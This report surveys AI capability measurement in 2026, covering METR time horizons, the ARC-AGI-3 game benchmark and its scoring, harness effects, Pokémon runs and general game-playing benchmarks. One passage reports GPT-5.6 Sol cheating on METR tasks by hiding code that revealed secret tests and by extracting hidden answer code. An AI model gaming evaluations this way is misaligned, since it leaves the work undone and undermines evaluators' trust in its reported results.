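METR published the following estimates in January 2026, based on its current task suite. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so the estimates are approximate.

| Model | 50% horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
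| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The estimates depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised others, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for the older GPT-4 fell by 35%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since the start of 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that such a model can't do. The 80% figure is more reliable because the suite has more tasks around that length. It is also more relevant to someone delegating work, though the model would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

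A month later the method ran into a different problem. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how one scores these runs:

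| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the suite to measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The first row, which counts cheating as failure, is the most useful for an employer because cheating leaves the job undone. It may understate the model's ability, though, since the model might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating.

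By September, METR (2026) was using a different approach for Claude Opus 5.5, testing it on five tasks that included a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff reportedly found none of the designs useful. The models were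 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Beyond software with automatic scoring

A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't transfer directly to other work, because how long a task takes people is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a machine. METR found that horizons grew exponentially at similar rates in several other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

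In some fields a time horizon barely makes sense. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR's researchers tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed had little to do with whether the AI succeeded. They also cite a study that found only a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A 50% horizon in hours is of little use if an AI is about as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a three-hour one.

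Automatic scoring also makes the tasks unusually tidy. The agent knows what it has to produce, doesn't have to deal with other people, and gets full marks for anything that passes. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running a scorer. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that in November 2026 the best agent succeeded only 12% of the time on business tasks built to resemble real workplaces.

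The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October, the length of internal task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those extrapolations predicted. Real tasks are a better guide to usefulness than test items, but staff choose which tasks to hand over. If they give better models vaguer and harder work, the measured task length will grow more slowly than the models' abilities.

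## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small video games that come without instructions, unlike METR's tasks, which come with full instructions. It measures how well an AI system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar task. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it in March 2026. The best score rose from about 0.5% at release to 100% by November.

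### What the player sees

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so thinking slowly is not a disadvantage. A model receives the grid as text and is told in a short prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

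The designers kept words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and bump into each other. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them and be no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

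Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It tests companies' models on another 55 "semi-private" games, which the companies' servers receive during testing. It keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

In the public game cd82, the player has to recreate a target pattern, shown in the top-left corner, by dipping a container in paint. One key rotates the container and another dips it. The container's position determines which side gets the colour. A new player knows none of this and has to press keys to find out what each one does, guess that the pattern in the corner is the goal, and plan the moves that produce it.

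### Scoring by number of moves

A system that tried every key in every position might eventually win by luck, so ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for using few moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule for each completed level:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of moves the AI made and h is the human baseline. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. One that needs ten times as many would get 1% under the formula, but it would get nothing in official tests, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline. Thinking doesn't count as a move, however long it takes. Restarting a level does, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

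The game's score is a weighted average of its level scores:

game score = Σ(l × level score) / Σl

Each level is weighted by its number, l, and unfinished levels score zero. In a six-level game such as cd82, the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth less than 5% of the total and the last is worth 29%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so extra credit on early levels can't make up for missing later ones. The final result is the average over all the games.

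Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed only the first of seven levels in a game called ka59, taking 37 moves and scoring 2.04% for the game. The first level counts for at most 1/28 of the total, or 3.57%, so the model scored 57% on that level, which implies a baseline of about 28 moves.

Models that play very differently can get similar final scores. A model that finished every level using 1.8 times the baseline number of moves would score about 31%, while one that matched the baseline but got stuck halfway through every six-level game would score 29%.

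### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score means that, for each game, at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. ARC Prize excluded games that didn't meet this standard, so the score doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people solved the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers who tried r11l, the easiest game, solved it, compared with eight of 11 for cd82 and two of 14 for bp35. OpenAI later estimated from the records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

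The rule of two successes also lets in some games that few people could solve. If only one person in ten could solve a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers would solve it.

The baseline h is the median number of moves among people who finished the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning the analysis was chosen to produce a striking result. This criticism is fair to the slogan but too strong for the finding. An average human score of 48% would still have been nearly a hundred times the best model's score at launch, although the people and the model played different sets of games.

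ARC Prize also changed the baseline in April. It had used the second-best player, which made scores depend too much on one person's luck. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 under the old baseline, and the revised technical paper gives 0.50%.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got stuck

Later models initially did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models. They wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

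The most common failure was to find what a key did without working out a general rule. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to match the target, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 interpreted ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. It treated cd82 as a game about sand or flooding. Broad knowledge does harm here, because a model familiar with hundreds of games can easily find one that looks a bit similar and then waste moves testing the wrong rules.

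A model could win a level without understanding it. In the first level of ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly thought that clicking teleported its character, but it could win the level despite this mistake. The win seemed to confirm its theory, which made things worse on the second level. That level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

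The two models scored similarly but failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but didn't stick with it. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then kept suggesting the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because the model didn't return its reasoning in the normal test. ARC Prize had to use a separate setup that prompted it to explain itself more.

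### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026 OpenAI found another possible reason for such behaviour, after its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The result surprised the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to the harness.

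GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before it replies. ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost the results of its early experiments.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces old parts of a conversation with a summary instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

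The harness may therefore explain part of GPT-5.5's indecision, because a model that can't read its earlier reasoning is likely to keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing. This explanation works less well for Opus 4.7, which instead stuck to a bad theory.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI used the public games, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

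Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as legitimate because they were general features available to every customer, but he ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark. Earlier tests show why he made that distinction. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. Few people solved all of bp35, but at least ten of the 14 testers finished six levels, so the game wasn't impossibly hard to start. The Duke team had developed its harness on three other public games, and the strategies it built in evidently helped with some new games but not others.

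### From 0.5% to 100%

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own memory features, which for Astra meant keeping its hidden reasoning and using compaction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
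|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
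| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without specifying the harness. It lists 99.95% for GPT-6, matching the Provider Adapter run, so it probably shows each model's best score. GPT-6.2's 100% therefore probably comes from that harness too. The highest score in the table that definitely comes from the Standard harness is Astra's 62.7%.

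The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports of the improvement compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still an eightfold increase in less than two months, so better memory settings can't explain all of it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. This is a bit puzzling, since a model that isn't reasoning should have little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for most of the gain at that setting, or "none" may not switch off all reasoning. ARC Prize didn't test compaction and preserved reasoning separately. It also reports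 single runs, so small differences such as 98.4% against 99.9% don't mean much.

The better run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. That is about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they solved. If people also solve 42% of these games, a human solution costs about $35, a tenth as much as one from Astra.

### Turning a game into symbols

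ARC Prize attributes much of Astra's success to the way it took notes. In a game called s5i5, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the parts of the game with colours 8 and 10. In another game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Nobody had given Astra this notation. In July, Opus 5 had similarly written equations for reflections.

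Notes like these are short enough to fit easily into the little that the Standard harness preserves, and precise enough to calculate with. A player who writes "this key turns the container by a quarter", rather than just "the container turned", could work out where the container will be after three presses without using any moves. Opus 4.7 missed this step in cd82.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more advanced harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added programs for combat and moving guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This check would help with the problem in ka59, because Astra can win a level by luck with a false rule, but that rule will probably lead to a wrong prediction before long. *Schema* (2026) also builds agents around writing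 a program that reproduces an unknown game's rules.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve.

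However, counting moves favours a player who thinks for a long time before acting. The human testers had up to about 20 minutes for each game and earned their bonus by finishing games, so it often made sense for them to press a key and see what happened. Astra could write pages of reasoning between moves without losing points. It needed less experience of the game than people did, but it didn't necessarily learn with less effort.

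### Equal on one test, far apart on the next

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the older set of visual puzzles, don't predict how well a model will do on these games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on it. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7%. But on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%.

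One likely reason is that the older puzzles provide all the evidence at the start. In a game, the player has to gather evidence by trying things, then remember it over many moves. A model can be excellent at finding patterns in examples but bad at deciding what to try next.

Developers may also have trained their models heavily on the older puzzles. ARC Prize suspects this because Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an ARC-AGI puzzle, used the standard number-to-colour code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Practice on very similar puzzles could give two models the same high score without making them equally good at learning anything else. Some of the 70-point gap could also come from the harnesses, since ARC Prize's results page doesn't list which one either model used.

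Other recent models besides Inkling 2 Small also do badly. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. Despite GPT-6.2's perfect score, a company that uses a small, cheap model may well have one that still can't play these games.

### Whether the weakness has closed

There is a strong case that it has, at least for the best models. They learned games they hadn't seen, without instructions or hints from the harness about how to play. By mid-November, six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 96%, so this isn't one company's lucky result. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

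The main objection is that these games are a narrow sample of unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. One studio also made all of them in the same format. That format has been public since ARC Prize previewed three games in July 2025, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The technical paper warns that this could raise scores without improving performance on other tasks. Keeping the test games private doesn't prevent this, because the model would learn how to explore this kind of game.

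The best way to settle this is to test the same models on unfamiliar games made by someone else, as Guanghan Ning did with Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Claude Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, however, ARC Prize put models of Fable's class at only about 20%, compared with 30% for Opus 5. Opus 5 also improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

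Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. Most plausibly, the new skill is partly general and works best on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. But these results are for a model from July, and GPT-6.2 might do much better on Witness.

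The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, initially gave Astra the same score on its general Intelligence Index as the model Astra replaced. The company released a harder version of the index the next day, so this is only weak evidence that a huge gain on ARC-AGI-3 can come without one elsewhere.

When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were failing at the games, ARC Prize argued that agents would fail in the same ways on unfamiliar websites and internal business software. By the same logic, success at the games should suggest that agents will do better at that work. But success is a less reliable sign than failure was, because developers can train models on grid games far more easily than on thousands of companies' private software.

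ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and it says the same about Astra. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation is now considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Open-ended innovation will be much harder to score because it has no winning position and no obvious human baseline for the number of moves.

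## Playing commercial video games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are given to a model as text, pause while it thinks, and take a person about twenty minutes. In most commercial games, the player has to read a crowded screen, react while enemies are moving, remember a map much bigger than the screen, and pursue a goal over thousands of actions. So the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores of autumn 2026 don't show whether a model could play a typical commercial game.

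### From screenshot to button press

Among commercial games, Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from the 1990s, has had the most attention from people testing language models. The player explores a fictional region, catches creatures, trains them to fight, and wins by beating a series of expert trainers. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet played it in early 2025. Before each button press, the model wrote a paragraph of reasoning. In one, it noted that a wild creature called a Zubat had interrupted its walk to position (24,24), and it decided to run away to save resources.

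A decision like this can go wrong at several points. The harness takes a screenshot, and the model has to work out what it shows. If the model mistakes a wall for a path, even a perfect plan will fail. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that models were weak at reading a game's state from images, and *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that they didn't yet make good use of images.

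Next, the model has to combine what it sees with what it has already done. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) tested this separately from vision, using 25 Infocom text adventures. The models had the full game history in their context windows, but they still sometimes treated objects as picked up when they weren't. In *Zork I*, models were wrong about which room they had dropped a matchbook in.

The model also needs to keep track of the game's layout. In *Wishbringer*, another of the text adventures, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just followed. A person would probably remember the cliff as a place, while the models had a list of moves and didn't reliably work out the layout from it.

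The model then has to choose what to do, and a bad assumption can waste a lot of time. David Hershey, who runs the Claude project at Anthropic, told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make a guess and then spend hours making "dumb decisions" based on it. Earlier models tended to continue indefinitely. Finally, the model has to press the right button and check that the press worked. If it doesn't notice that its character hasn't moved, every later step of the plan starts from the wrong place.

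### The Pokémon runs

Hershey started the project in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first it was an achievement for the model to leave the main character's house and find Professor Oak, who gives the player their first Pokémon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further, but it sometimes spent days stuck in Viridian Forest, an early area laid out like a maze. The model took about 35,000 actions to complete a small part of the game and hadn't finished it after more than a month of public attempts.

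Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, in 2025 after 406 hours. People usually need about 25 to 30 hours, so Gemini took roughly fifteen times as long. Its total includes the time it spent thinking, so it reflects slowness as well as mistakes. Gemini also had "significant technical support", according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, and TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reports light intervention by Joel Z, the independent engineer who ran the project.

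According to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, OpenAI's o3 later finished Red in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470, a drop of almost two thirds. Comparing GPT-5's steps with Claude's 35,000 actions would be misleading, because one project may count each button press while another counts a decision that covers several presses.

Progress was uneven across companies. Claude Opus 4.5 came out after GPT-5 and had a longer time horizon on METR's software tasks, but it still hadn't finished Pokémon Red on Anthropic's stream by January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*. The two models used different harnesses, so this may not mean that GPT-5 was the better player.

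In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed, a remake of Red, using only what was on the screen and a minimal harness. The blogger qingze complains in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that the company published no step count, cost or code. The blogger built a similarly restricted harness and gave the model a Chinese fan translation of the game. Fable 5 won the first of the eight gym badges in 1,785 turns for $65.40, and had moved on to the next area when the run stopped at 2,000 turns. The result makes Anthropic's claim more believable, but it is one run through the easiest part of the game. At the same rate, eight badges would take about 14,000 turns and cost over $500.

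In July 2026 OpenAI mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed. The runs are good evidence that leading models can now finish a very long game that they once could not. It is hard to judge from them how efficiently the models play, because a fair comparison with Gemini's 406 hours would require the playing time and a description of the harness.

### How much the harness can do

The harness can take over almost any part of the decision. It can read the character's position from the game's memory, so the model doesn't have to find it in the picture. It can keep a map, list the legal moves, or give hints when the model gets stuck.

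An extreme case is a September 2026 run by Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of options the harness writes for it. Jev isn't a language model and can't read the screen. It beat Pokémon Red in about a week, but Claude Opus 5 monitored the game log and rewrote the options, and viewers sent in tips. Tom's Hardware counted 474 entries in the harness's list of changes, most of them responses to particular failures. At one point Jev had walked into the same closed entrance 53 times, and at another it had used one ladder 124 times in ten minutes.

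A second developer, Christian Mathiesen, built his own harness for Jev to play Pokémon. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left the starting town. He then had the harness read the game's memory and list the legal options, so Jev only had to pick one. Both versions used the same decision model, so much of the credit for playing the game belongs to the harness.

Pokémon also lets a player that makes many mistakes finish eventually, because losing only sets the player back and doesn't end the game. Jev lost to the final opponent after beating the four trainers before him, had to fight all four again, and won later that day. In the compounding formula for long tasks, a single error ruins the whole job, but Pokémon is much closer to a job in which somebody can always redo the last part.

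### A long game but a familiar one

In the talk *Measuring AGI Through Games No One Has Seen Before* (2025), published by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize asked what beating Pokémon proves. He argued that winning a familiar game is an easier test than discovering unfamiliar rules.

Pokémon Red is about thirty years old, and the web has many fan-made walkthroughs, maps and tables of which creatures beat which. A model trained on web pages has almost certainly processed a lot of them. The first gym leader, Brock, uses rock creatures, which are weak against water. A model can prepare for this before the first battle, while a child new to the game may learn it by losing.

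Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slow to get through Viridian Forest despite this knowledge. A player following a guide's instruction to go north still has to know which way is north on the screen and whether they have been down this path before. The game therefore mostly tests vision, keeping track of a map and persistence, and much less the ability to work out new rules.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed but scored well under 50% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, even with its memory restored. Most of those games are far shorter than Pokémon, and nobody had written a guide to them before their release.

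### Tests with many games

A single game can't show how well a model plays in general, so researchers have built benchmarks out of several. Hu and colleagues used six popular games, including platformers, puzzles and story games, to test 13 models. Their harness has separate perception, memory and reasoning modules that testers can switch on or off. If a model does much better with the perception module on, difficulty reading the screen was probably holding it back. The games remained difficult for all the models but separated strong ones from weak ones.

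Park and colleagues tested 15 models on 12 commercial games from six genres, including StarCraft II and Minecraft. The harness simplifies the games a great deal, so the test is less severe than it sounds.

| Game | What the model chooses | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario | How high to jump, while Mario runs right automatically | Distance travelled before dying |
| Street Fighter III | Moves such as "low punch" or "move closer" | Stages cleared |
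| Pokémon Red | Ready-made tools or single buttons | Progress through 12 story events, up to beating Brock |
| StarCraft II | One of 72 commands, such as training a unit | Wins against the game's own AI |
| Stardew Valley | Farming actions such as watering crops | Profit in the first 13 days of the game |

In Super Mario, the harness also gives the model the coordinates of every obstacle and enemy. The model doesn't have to find Mario on the screen or control most of his movement. A high score would show that it can judge jumps from numbers, a much narrower skill than playing the whole game.

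Proprietary models did much better than open ones in the single-player games, but the gap narrowed when models competed against each other. The proprietary models also gained more from harnesses that made them reflect and plan. Park and colleagues then trained smaller models on records of larger ones playing. The smaller models improved at games that weren't in the records, and even at some mathematics and web tasks.

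*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection, with 118 simple arcade-style games. A short script defines each game, so researchers can easily write new ones that no model has seen. The harness converts the screen into a map of text characters and provides the rules in plain English at every move. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, finding the rules is most of the challenge.

Even so, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini won only 10.27% of the time, and it never won on 477 of the 540 levels. About half of its moves had no meaningful effect, such as walking into a wall or undoing the previous move. Trouble reading images can't explain these failures because there were no pictures, and ignorance of the rules can't explain them either.

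Li and colleagues also compared six models from 2024 and 2025 on six of the games. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won 50% of the time at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, while a small neural network trained for the task by reinforcement learning won 12%. The language models were still generally less reliable than older search programs, which try out possible moves in a copy of the game before choosing one.

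In this test, the model is given only the current position, with no record of earlier moves. Li and colleagues found that adding a history for the models of 2025 cost more without raising the win rate much. But GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its earlier reasoning, so the lack of memory probably matters more now, and adding it might help the models of 2026 a lot.

All three papers tested models older than the leading ones of autumn 2026, so their scores don't measure how well current models play. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast that a 10% win rate may no longer be accurate.

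### When the game doesn't wait

People play some of these games under time pressure, but the harnesses mostly remove it. Li and colleagues' harness sends the model a position and waits for its answer before making the move. Park and colleagues describe a similar loop. This is a sensible way to test reasoning, but it doesn't measure how quickly a model can react.

If an enemy reaches Mario two seconds after appearing and a model needs five seconds to read the screen and decide to jump, Mario dies before the model can act, even if jumping was the right choice. A person reacts in about a quarter of a second. Thinking for longer usually improves a model's choices, so in a fast game the developer has to give up some quality to get an answer in time. GPT-6 Astra could write pages between moves in ARC-AGI-3, but a model that did so in Street Fighter would be knocked down before it chose its first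 move.

VideoGameBench, another benchmark from 2025, requires models to read the screen and play in real time. A bad score on such a test has at least two possible causes: the model chose the wrong action, or it chose the right one too late. Rerunning the game with pauses would distinguish between them.

Slow thinking may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a model can write a program that reacts in milliseconds and then spend its own time on strategy. In Park and colleagues' version of Minecraft, models already act by writing JavaScript code, and Astra wrote programs to find its way through a maze in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This would work best where the harness supplies exact positions, because otherwise the program would need some way to find the enemy in an image.

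### A new game in tens of hours

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who worked on GVGAI-LLM, thinks researchers in the field have set too easy a target. In a 2026 paper, he and his colleagues argue that a truly general player should be able to learn any new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Their proposed test, described in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, is to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without training on any of them first. They call this a challenge that "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

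The paper's argument is based on how earlier systems won. Reinforcement learning can produce a superhuman player, but it may take millions or billions of simulated games, and the player can fail if the colours on the screen change. Search programs like those that play chess need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models have neither problem, but according to the summary of the paper in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they have succeeded mainly at well-known games, with a harness built for each one.

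The prediction that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen no longer holds in general, given the autumn's ARC-AGI-3 results. The paper's claim about custom harnesses is also weaker now, because ARC Prize allowed only general memory features in Astra's best official run and, if Anthropic's account is right, Fable 5 beat FireRed with very little help. But Jev's 474 changes show that the old approach is still in use.

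Togelius and colleagues also suspect that general game playing will need entirely new architectures, partly because models train on text and not on sequences of moves. The 2026 results are evidence against this too, since GPT-5.6 Sol improved so much from a change of memory settings alone, but they apply only to small games. A thirty-hour game is ninety times as long as the twenty minutes that ARC Prize gave its human testers, and a player has to keep building on what it learned in the first hour. Success at a twenty-minute puzzle is weak evidence that a model can do this.

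The proposed test therefore remains valid, and the claim that nobody has passed it still holds. The complaint that nobody is seriously trying is more doubtful. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 uses Gemini's reasoning to play 3D games, including some it didn't train on, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes research partnerships with several game studios. This is serious work on general game-playing AI, although playing parts of an unfamiliar game falls short of finishing a hundred such games.

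The paper's explanation of why models are so much better at programming has also held up well. It describes coding as a kind of game with clear rules and immediate feedback, which models have practised intensively. This is close to Karpathy's argument about verifiable tasks. It also helps explain why, as Togelius notes in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, a model can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play it. Writing the game is programming, while playing it requires seeing and keeping track of what is happening, skills that training on code does much less to develop.

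The comparison with people isn't entirely fair because, as Togelius and colleagues acknowledge, designers tailor games to human abilities and common sense. Someone who buys a new western game already knows what a horse is and has probably used a similar controller for years, so their ten hours of learning build on a lifetime of experience. A game designed around the strengths of a language model might take a person much longer to learn.

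The top 100 games would also be a poor test for a model that has already read guides to them. A better test would use games released after the model's training ended, with web search turned off. In a small version of this test, the programmer vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that beats the Steam game Gambonanza on its own and without prior knowledge. He finished the game in about two hours on his first casual attempt, so a win wouldn't show that an AI can play a game that takes tens of hours.

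## Memory and learning on the job

People usually get much better at a game over thirty hours of play, and they improve at most jobs in the same way. A language model normally doesn't, because its developer sets its weights during training and doesn't change them after release. If a user corrects a model's report on Monday, the correction goes into the context window, and the model can follow it for the rest of the conversation. A new conversation on Tuesday starts with the same weights and an empty window, so the model will probably repeat the mistake unless the user or the harness adds a saved note about the correction. GPT-5's score of 0 out of 10 for storing long-term memories, in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, reflects this limitation.

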